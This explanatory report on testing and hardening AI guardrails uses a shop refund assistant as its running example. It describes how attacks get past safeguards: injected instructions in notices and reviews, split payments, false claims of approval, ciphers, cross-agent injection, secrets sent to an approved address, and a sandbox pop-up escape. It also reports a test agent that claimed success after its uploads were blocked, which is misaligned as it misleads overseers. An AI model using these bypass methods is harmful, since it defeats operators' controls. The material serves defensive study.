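Working attacks are the riskiest thing to publish, at least until developers have fixed the weakness. GAO withheld the prompts that had worked, and the UK's AI Security Institute withheld its code and successful prefixes. Both still told the public that guardrails could fail, but outsiders can't easily check results published without the attacks.

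### How much should a refusal explain?

Each refusal also reveals something about a chatbot's guardrails. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a chatbot can safely explain in its refusals when an attacker reads all of them. In the paper's example, a tenant asks an AI agent to read a notice from the landlord and update the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay a different account. The agent prepares a payment with the new amount and the attacker's account number, and a guardrail rejects it.

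If the guardrail returns only a notice that it can't complete the request, the agent gives up and the rent payment stays wrong. If the notice includes the rule that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker supplies a forged one. A better message would state that the tenant asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of a condition he could meet with a forged record.

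FORK is a guardrail trained to write messages like the third one. It checks each action or reply the agent proposes and either allows it or refuses with an explanation. It also receives a copy of the user's original request by a protected route, so the attacker can't alter that copy. Under its fixed instructions, a refusal should identify a problem that others can check, without revealing how the guardrail detected it or suggesting a fix that an attacker could supply just by making a claim.

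The researchers trained FORK against an automated attacker on 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated setting. The attacker could change the messages and documents that the agent read. It had up to five attempts at each harmful goal and could see the guardrail's refusals between attempts. After each round, a language model analyzed the results and revised written lessons for either the attacker or the guardrail. The guardrail's lessons covered both what to block and what to say. The researchers also reused earlier versions of the attacker so that FORK would remain resistant to them.

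In 474 of the main test's 677 scenarios, an attacker interfered with a legitimate user's request. Each attacker had five attempts and needed only one success. Across three AI agents, attackers in those scenarios achieved an average of 78.4% of their goals without a guardrail and 14.1% with FORK running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best of the three rival guardrails reduced the average only to 55.0%. When no attacker was present, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with FORK as without it.

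The next table shows how much the wording of refusals matters for one agent, Qwen3-Next-80B, with the smaller Qwen3-32B as its guardrail. The second row shows the guardrail before training with one fixed refusal, and the third shows it before training with explanations that followed the hand-written instructions. The last row shows the guardrail after training against an attacker who couldn't read its refusals.

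| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed during attacks | Legitimate tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained, fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Untrained, with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| FORK, trained with refusals hidden from the attacker | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

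Before training, explanations helped attackers much more than they helped the agent. They raised attack success by nine percentage points and the completion of legitimate tasks during attacks by only 1.5. Attacks succeeded almost as rarely with FORK as with the fixed refusal, and with FORK the agent completed nearly ten percentage points more of its legitimate tasks under attack. But FORK had also learned to make different decisions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its messages.

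Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, the researchers kept FORK's learned decisions but replaced its messages with the fixed refusal. Attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with the fixed refusal and 22.1% with FORK's explanations. The agent completed 60.1% of legitimate tasks with the fixed refusal and 86.1% with the explanations. At least in this test, good explanations helped the agent a great deal without measurably helping the attacker.

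Man and colleagues trained each version of FORK only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their test attacker adapted during each attempt but had not practised against the finished guardrail. FORK also needs a trustworthy copy of the user's request, which some services may be unable to provide.

The problem is harder for a shop when the customer is the attacker. In the 203 scenarios of this kind, FORK still reduced attack success to between 14.7% and 34.6%, depending on the models used. But every request was harmful, so the results don't show how well FORK's refusals would serve an honest customer who had received the same message as a dishonest one.

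The principle behind FORK's messages is still useful to the shop. If the assistant tells the owner of the £160 coat that it can pay large refunds only for damaged goods, it gives her a reason to claim that the coat is torn. If it instead asks her to return the coat for inspection, it tells an honest customer what to do next without helping a dishonest one keep both the coat and the money.

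## How can defenders use the same knowledge in testing?

A customer has to work out the £100 limit from the assistant's answers, but the shop's staff can look it up. They can also read the refund tool's code and switch guardrails off one at a time to see which one stopped a message. With this access, they may find the gap between the written limit and what the refund tool allows before a customer does. They should test on a copy of the system, with invented customers and no real money.

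### From rules to test cases

The testers begin by writing down each rule, what the shop wants it to achieve, its exceptions and whatever enforces it.

| Written rule | Intent | Exception | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to £100 on an order | Staff look at larger refunds | Goods that arrived damaged | The refund tool, for each payment |
| Refund damaged goods in full | Compensate people whose goods really arrived damaged | None | Nothing beyond the model's judgement |
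| Never reveal another customer's orders | Protect customers' privacy | None | The permission check and the output guard model |

This list shows two weaknesses before anyone sends a message. The limit applies to an order, but the tool checks a payment. Also, no control confirms that the goods were damaged.

For each rule, the testers then write pairs of nearly identical requests, one the shop wants to grant and one it doesn't. A customer might ask for £90 back on an undamaged £90 coat, or for £160 back on an undamaged £160 coat in two payments. She might ask when her own parcel will arrive, or when her neighbour's will. An assistant that refuses both parcel questions protects the neighbour's privacy but fails to help the customer with her own order, and it would still get full marks on a test made up only of forbidden requests.

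Some pairs are identical. A customer whose lamp arrived cracked and one whose lamp arrived intact can send the same message, so no change to the system prompt will help the assistant tell them apart. The shop needs a fact from outside the chat, such as a warehouse worker's record of the returned lamp.

Next, the testers vary things that shouldn't affect the outcome. The customer can make no special claim, say she is the regional manager, or say that an employee has already approved the refund. She can ask in one message or after an unrelated honest request. Assistants failed more often after an unrelated honest request in experiments by Hashemi Rad and colleagues. Her text can arrive through the chat box, in a photograph or in a note on her account. Testing ten pairs of requests with every combination of the three claims, two conversation lengths and three sources produces 180 forbidden requests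 and 180 allowed ones.

The testers should decide the right outcome for each request beforehand, and check the payment records as well as the reply, because an assistant can apologise for refusing a refund and pay it anyway. They should also record which guardrail acted. Suppose 18 of the forbidden requests succeed, a bypass rate of 10%, and the system blocks nine of the allowed ones, a false refusal rate of 5%. If all 18 bypasses are split payments, the programmer can make the refund tool add up the payments on each order. If the input guard model caused the nine false refusals by classifying complaints about exploding lamps as threats, making it stricter would annoy more customers and would not stop the split payments.

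### Which guardrail stopped the request?

If the shop doesn't record which guardrail acted, it could pay for a guard model that adds no protection. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a protected system's refusals came from its guard model and how many from the main model behind it.

When the researchers' guard model blocked a request, the software returned a fixed refusal without calling the main model. They could therefore count the guard model's blocks by looking for that exact text, and use another model to identify refusals among the remaining replies. Both steps used stored conversations, so the researchers didn't need to run new ones.

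They tested WildGuard with two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The table gives the results per 100 harmful requests.

| What WildGuard received | WildGuard's blocks | Main model's refusals | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, with the request in a picture | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
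| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row describes a mistake in testing. An attacker sends only the disguised request, so a guard model in service never sees the plain one. But test software often stores a single version of each request and gives it to every part of the system, so the guard model can see the plain request during a test. Zhang and colleagues found that four other published testing programs could not represent the difference between the two versions. In their own tests, the mistake reduced the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%, which would lead an operator to think the guard model was excellent at detecting disguised requests.

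The situation in the first row can occur in deployed systems. In a separate test, the researchers sent the same undisguised requests as text and as pictures of the text. WildGuard blocked all 100 of the text versions and none of the pictures. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the text versions and none of the pictures. The software gave these two guards only the text accompanying each picture, so they blocked no harmless pictures either. GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 requests in both forms.

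The total number of refusals hid this difference. With InternVL3-8B as the main model, the system refused all 100 pictures when paired with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 when paired with a text-only guard model, but none of those 91 refusals came from the guard model. Pixtral-12B refused much less often, and 60% of the picture attacks succeeded without a guard model. The two text-only guard models left the rate at 59% and 61%, while GuardReasoner-VL cut it to 2%. An operator who switched from InternVL3-8B to Pixtral-12B could lose protection they had wrongly credited to their guard model.

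The shop's customers send photographs of broken lamps, so its testers should check whether the input guard model reads any writing in the photographs. They should also run each test with the guard model on and again with it off. The difference in successful bypasses between the two runs measures how many the guard model prevents. Its share of refusals doesn't measure this, because a guard model that acts first also blocks requests that the main model would have refused anyway.

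### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the shop makes its repairs, tries 300 new forbidden requests and sees no bypasses. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would produce no failures only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

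A rate just under 1% may still be too high. If the shop received 10,000 such requests a month, it could wrongly grant almost 100 of them. Likewise, if a test of 300 honest requests produces no wrongful blocks, the false refusal rate could still be just under 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 stories and sent each ten times, and the assistant always responded to a given story the same way, they would have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be about 9.5%. Rewording one story about a lamp 300 times has much the same problem.

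Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. Suppose one story in 10,000 always gets a refund. Testers who choose 300 stories at random have a 97% chance of missing it, and their estimate of the failure rate will still be correct. But an adaptive attacker doesn't choose stories at random, and once she finds that one, she can use it every time.

The shop therefore needs a second kind of test, in which a skilled person or an automated attacker is given the rules and tries to obtain a forbidden refund within a fixed budget of time and messages. Testers should report that budget with the result, for example "Two testers who had read the system prompt found no bypass in 40 hours and 2,000 messages." This doesn't provide a failure rate, but it lets readers judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

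Recent models make this second test more important. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful goals and had three models check each apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

After each repair, the testers rerun the old cases to check that known gaps stay closed and honest customers still get their money. Passing those cases is weak evidence that the repair will stop new attacks, because the programmer had them in mind when making it. Someone else should read the repair and write new cases. For instance, if the refund tool now adds up all card payments on an order, the new tester might ask for half the refund as store credit.

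### A clean result, then a bypass

Because Claude Fable 5 could be very useful for cyberattacks, Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers (its name for its guard models) to block requests for help with them. According to Anthropic, an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work. SC Media, drawing on the model's system card, reports about 100,000 attempts and two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks.

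Dividing 3 by 100,000 doesn't show that the failure rate is below 0.003%, because the participants learned from their failures, so their attempts weren't independent. The AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a bypass in a brief period of testing.

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

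This bypass was consistent with the bounty's result, because the participants were looking for a universal jailbreak and the Amazon researchers had found a narrow one. Anthropic argued that the bypass was also minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for that increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the benefit.

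### What informed testers found

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let government testers see much more than an ordinary user could. The testers came from Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave testers early versions of its classifiers, the classifiers' scores, and documents covering their design, known weaknesses and detailed content rules. The testers also had versions of the models with no protection, partial protection and full protection, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. The shop's testers can likewise start by checking whether a story fools the main model alone. If it doesn't, its failure against the complete system isn't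 evidence that the guard models work.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and models without some of their usual guardrails. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI turned off certain safeguards so that testers could examine others separately, and it suspended account bans. US CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf.

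| Company | What the testers found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | False notes that a person had reviewed the content got past classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Anthropic | Ciphers and substituted characters disguised requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
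| Anthropic | Harmful text passed when split into innocent-looking pieces | Improved its filters for those blind spots |
| Anthropic | An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Began using the result to improve its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent could help an attacker take over a session | Fixed them within one business day |
| OpenAI | More than a dozen weaknesses affected its biological safeguards | Changed product settings, enforcement and classifier training |

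The first finding is an example of a pretext, like the customer's claim that an employee has already approved her refund. Anthropic could patch that weakness directly, but it treated the encoded universal jailbreak as a sign that the design itself was at fault. When a customer's story gets through, the shop can likewise block that particular story or stop giving refunds based on customers' claims alone.

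The ChatGPT Agent case shows why testers should also attack the layers together. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the two software flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. A security engineer testing only the software, or an AI specialist testing only the model, might have dismissed each weakness as harmless.

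Anthropic says the inside information let testers concentrate on likely weak points "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". Neither company compared these testers with equally skilled people who lacked the information, so their accounts don't measure how much it helped. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls such access necessary for the institute's work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses the companies' reports of concrete improvements. But none of the four accounts gives failure rates from before and after the repairs.

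OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would be much harder for a real attacker to find. By the end of the main testing period, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings. An ordinary account would probably have been banned first. The shop should record whether each bypass needed inside knowledge and how many warnings it set off, so that it can start by repairing those that are easiest to find and set off the fewest warnings.

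### Paying outsiders to look

Bug bounties bring in people with ideas that the staff and hired testers haven't had, but also many reports, so a company needs to define success precisely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five of the company's biological safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants receive those questions and free access to the protected model.

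Rewards for conventional security flaws can be higher than those for guardrail bypasses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports the new maximum for an exceptional flaw in OpenAI's software. Conventional flaws are also usually easier to define and repair.

A new version of Guardrails AI removed a flaw that let code hidden in files run. But a bypass of a trained guardrail has no faulty line of code to correct, and it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The same bypass may also work on several companies' models. techUK (2025), a British trade association, published an argument that the standard system for registering and ranking software flaws will not work for AI threats.

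OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, deals with this by accepting the problems that most resemble software flaws. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, prompt injections and similar problems must be reproducible at least half the time, and reports must describe something OpenAI can fix with definite steps. Jailbreaks in general are out of scope. Under such rules, the shop would accept a report that two £80 payments escape the refund limit, but perhaps not one about a sad story that works one time in five, even though the story could cost it just as much money.

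### Reporting a bypass

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute considered how far the methods for handling software flaws could be adapted to bypasses. In a joint post, published on the institute's site as *From bugs to bypasses*, they cautiously welcomed public reporting programmes and bounties. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the post drew partly on the institute's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

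The NCSC and the institute advise a developer to put its own security in order first, or it may mishandle the reports it receives. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also recommend defining the programme's scope clearly, dealing with known weaknesses before launch, and making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier. They warn that sorting through reports can take considerable effort, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

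They left open how to judge a bypass's severity when nobody knows where people will use the model. A trick that makes a chatbot ignore its operator's instructions might produce a rude poem in one service and an unauthorised refund in another.

Anthropic proposed a partial answer in mid-2026, with a draft five-level scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could learn of it. It can change over time even if the model stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe result in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it.

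Researchers who want to report a jailbreak still have few good options. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered specific ways to report one. Both authors test models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have an interest in better terms. They object that the companies' bounty programs for biological jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has fixed. A participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn that competitor. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see.

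Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address Grok's developer gives for reporting model problems, and received only an automatic reply.

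Anthropic's newer programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. The CERT Coordination Center has played this role for the software industry since 1988, coordinating fixes among companies and publishing advisories after the fixes are released. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, though developers don't have to respond to these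 reports.

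## Which changes make the knowledge less useful to attackers?

The shop's testers found that the refund tool checks each payment instead of the whole order, and that nothing confirms a customer's claim of damage. The shop would do better to leave refund decisions to software that doesn't take the customer's story as input than to add firmer instructions to the system prompt, because a customer who read those instructions could look for a story that satisfies them.

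### Rules the conversation cannot change

In the repaired version, the assistant can request a refund but can't issue one. It sends the payment system an order number and an amount. The payment system adds the amount to any earlier refunds on that order, including store credit, and pays if the total is £100 or less. If the total is larger, it pays only if it finds a staff approval or a warehouse record of damage. The model can't create either record, so even if it accepts a customer's claim that her coat is torn, she gets a returns label instead of a £160 refund.

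Permission works the same way. When a customer logs in, the shop's software attaches her account to the session and passes that account to each tool, whatever she types. If she writes that she is the regional manager, she still has only a customer's rights, because a real manager would log in as staff.

Someone who knows these rules can still ask for £100 on an order without a good reason, but the shop can now calculate the most it could lose. Fifty such orders would cost it at most £5,000, however convincing the stories were. The rules also inconvenience some honest customers. The woman with the cracked £140 lamp used to get her money within a minute, and now she has to post the lamp back and wait. The payment system also can't account for information it lacks, such as a refund the customer's bank has already made.

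### Giving the assistant less power

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its current job. A shopper asking which lamp is brighter doesn't need a refund, so the shop can leave the refund tool out of conversations about products. An instruction hidden in a product review then can't trigger a refund, even if the attacker who wrote it knows exactly how the tool works.

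Progent applies this principle to AI agents by checking the name and details of every tool call against a set of rules. The rules can become stricter automatically, but loosening them requires approval. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that Progent reduced attack success on the AgentDojo tasks from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests with GPT-4o. The agent completed 76.3% of its tasks when not under attack, down from 79.4%. During attacks it completed 61.3% of its legitimate tasks, up from 54.0%, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it.

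CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, also restricts where an agent's instructions can come from. It uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls. The quarantined model reads outside material, such as reviews, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy before making it.

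Suppose a shopper asks which of two lamps reviewers find brighter, and wants the answer by email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the reviews, has the quarantined model pick a lamp, and emails the result to the address on the shopper's account. One review contains an instruction for AI assistants to refund a stranger. The quarantined model reads it but has no refund tool, and the program has no refund step. Even if the review's author knew the whole design, he couldn't add one, but he might get the quarantined model to name the wrong lamp. CaMeL also trusts the user's own request, so it doesn't protect against a customer who lies about damage.

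*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

The loss was larger in a later test of systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran five models on 112 professional tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

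Across 949 fixed attacks on each model, CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. An adaptive attacker might have done better against GPT-5.5.

All the attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, someone planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent asked a second agent for information about the applicants, summarised it and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated the planted instruction as untrusted data, but the third received it as part of a request from the coordinator, which it trusted. The third agent therefore also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

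Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. None of the attacks then succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) raises a different objection, that CaMeL's policies are "temporally local". They apply to individual tool calls, so rules about a whole sequence of actions are harder to express. The shop's limit is such a rule. Each of two £80 payments is acceptable on its own, so a policy has to take account of the first to reject the second.

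### An approved address with a secret in the message

A fixed rule protects only against what it checks for. Singh and Srinivasa studied this in November 2026 with a coding agent that had to upload status reports. The agent ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with no network connection, and a separate program outside the sandbox sent its approved requests. The approval rule checked a request's destination but not its contents. When a planted instruction told the agent to include a secret in its report, the program sent the secret to the approved address.

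The table gives the results of their largest test, which ran 18 attack tasks and 12 legitimate ones twice under each set of controls. Harm meant revealing the secret, contacting a forbidden address or changing a protected file.

| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on tool calls | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
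| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets in each message | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored the uploads but let secrets out again. The last control searched messages for complete lines from the secret file. One attack got past it both times by sending the secret's value without the label that preceded it in the file. In another test, the search also missed a secret that the attack had encoded.

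The researchers then allowed only four exact messages. This blocked both attack runs. It also blocked both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different form. After each refusal, the agent still reported that it had published the report. A version that accepted different forms of line break let both legitimate uploads through and still blocked both attacks.

These tests used one small local model and very few tasks, and the final rule covered only one fixed public message. They show that approving an address doesn't make a message safe, but they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would work elsewhere. If the shop's assistant reports damaged parcels to a courier, the shop could replace the assistant's free-text emails with a form for the order number and type of damage. The form would have no space for a stranger's address, but it would also have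 no space to explain unusual damage.

### The way out of Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations, an optional ChatGPT setting that removes some functions to improve security. It began extending the setting to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting turns off features such as Agent Mode and file downloads, and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. With that limit, a prompt injection can't send a user's data to an attacker by making ChatGPT request a page from the attacker's website. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

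In 2023, Willison proposed the two-model arrangement that CaMeL uses. Willison (2026) values Lockdown Mode because ordinary software enforces its limits, so attackers have no AI judge to fool. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attempt to extract their data.

However, the software had a gap in the sandbox where ChatGPT previews web pages it has written. ChatGPT blocked a page's direct attempts to open a pop-up window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, and a second page nested inside the first could open one. The new window was outside the sandbox and free of Lockdown Mode's restrictions, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains.

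An attacker could set up a custom GPT that produced such a page and persuade someone to chat with it. In ChatGPT's older desktop app, the victim's messages could then reach the attacker's server without another click, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. OpenAI removed the two permissions that allowed this on 18 September 2026. Check Point, the security company that found the flaw, confirmed that its method no longer worked and disclosed the details in November.

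The attacker needed to understand pop-up windows, and knowing which requests the model refuses wouldn't have helped. Other supposedly isolated parts of ChatGPT have had similar problems. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a route to the internet from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A week before the Lockdown Mode disclosure, another company described a separate preview-feature flaw that let attackers take over accounts. An operator that relies on isolation therefore has to list every route by which data can leave, and update the list whenever it adds a feature.

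### From written rules to guard models

A person or a program has to judge whether an explanation of chemistry is safe to give, because there is no record to check it against, as there is for a payment amount. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented attempt to do this. Sharma and colleagues trained these guard models on examples generated from a written constitution.

Besides those examples, the training data included attacks generated by a language model and ordinary harmless requests, which taught the guard models what not to block. The input guard model also learned to block attempts to set up a code for the reply. The output guard model learned to estimate, after each token, whether the complete reply would be harmful.

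In the first large test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. They knew its general architecture, but none found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. In a sample of their attacks, 14% succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone, 2% with the input guard model added, and 0.5% with both guard models. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

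A later version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants who passed at least one of eight questions. Together, these participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

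### Checking the question and answer together

The older guard models examined inputs and outputs separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two methods. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer. At the shop, a customer might ask the assistant to replace street names with names of lamps. A reply about "Aurora, number 14" would look like product information to a guard model that hadn't read her request.

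*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor published by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2026, describes an exchange classifier that reads each reply together with the request that led to it. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but the guard models needed 50% more computation. The researchers then put a lighter check in front, so that the exchange classifier had to examine only suspicious exchanges.

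In the final version, the low-compute check is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combined their scores to reach a verdict. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. An attacker who has learned to word a request so that it gets past one may still fail against the other.

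The table compares the four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Red-team queries | High-risk flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
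| Two-stage check | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one flaw and no universal jailbreak, but one flaw is too few for a precise comparison. If the final version had the same flaw rate as the two-stage check, 198,000 independent queries would reveal at most one flaw about 48% of the time. Even at the older design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time.

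Refusals may also have fallen less than Anthropic's main comparison suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of messages to 0.05%. But the version of the older design tested alongside the new ones refused only 0.073%, and the final version refused about a third less than that.

The bounty also missed some weaknesses. With considerable effort, outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage check. Davies and colleagues' automated search got past the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5.

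### Watching accounts

An attacker who has to search for a weakness leaves a record of blocked messages. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages can expect at most one block. Someone testing the boundary who sends the same number and has half of them blocked will have 500. An operator could review every account with at least ten blocks and rarely bother ordinary customers, although it would bother some chemists, because their blocks come in clusters.

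A ban forces the attacker to open a new account, and perhaps to pay again, but she keeps what she has learned. If the shop closes her account after it has paid her £65 claim and sent her £129 claim to staff, she can continue from there under another name. Bans can also come late. Anthropic took ten days to trace the group that used Claude Code for espionage, and by then some intrusions had succeeded.

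Attackers can weaken monitoring by spreading their queries across accounts, but a long search requires a great many accounts. Davies and colleagues' search used 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers. If half were blocked, a limit of ten blocks per account would allow only 20 queries each, and the search would need 33,000 accounts. Charging for accounts or verifying phone numbers would make that expensive. These measures would do less to stop the customer looking for the shop's £100 limit, who needs only ten requests and could divide them between a few relatives. An attacker who splits a task into harmless pieces may never trigger a block, so counting blocks may not reveal him.

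The shop could look for connections between accounts, such as a shared card, address or device. It would then have to store and compare more information about all its customers, most of whom are honest. Three students who share a house might look like one fraudster. If staff read the conversations to check, they may learn about a customer's illness or debts. The shop could keep only the number of refused claims for each account and delete it after a month, but a patient attacker could wait out the month.

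### Detecting attempts to extract the system prompt

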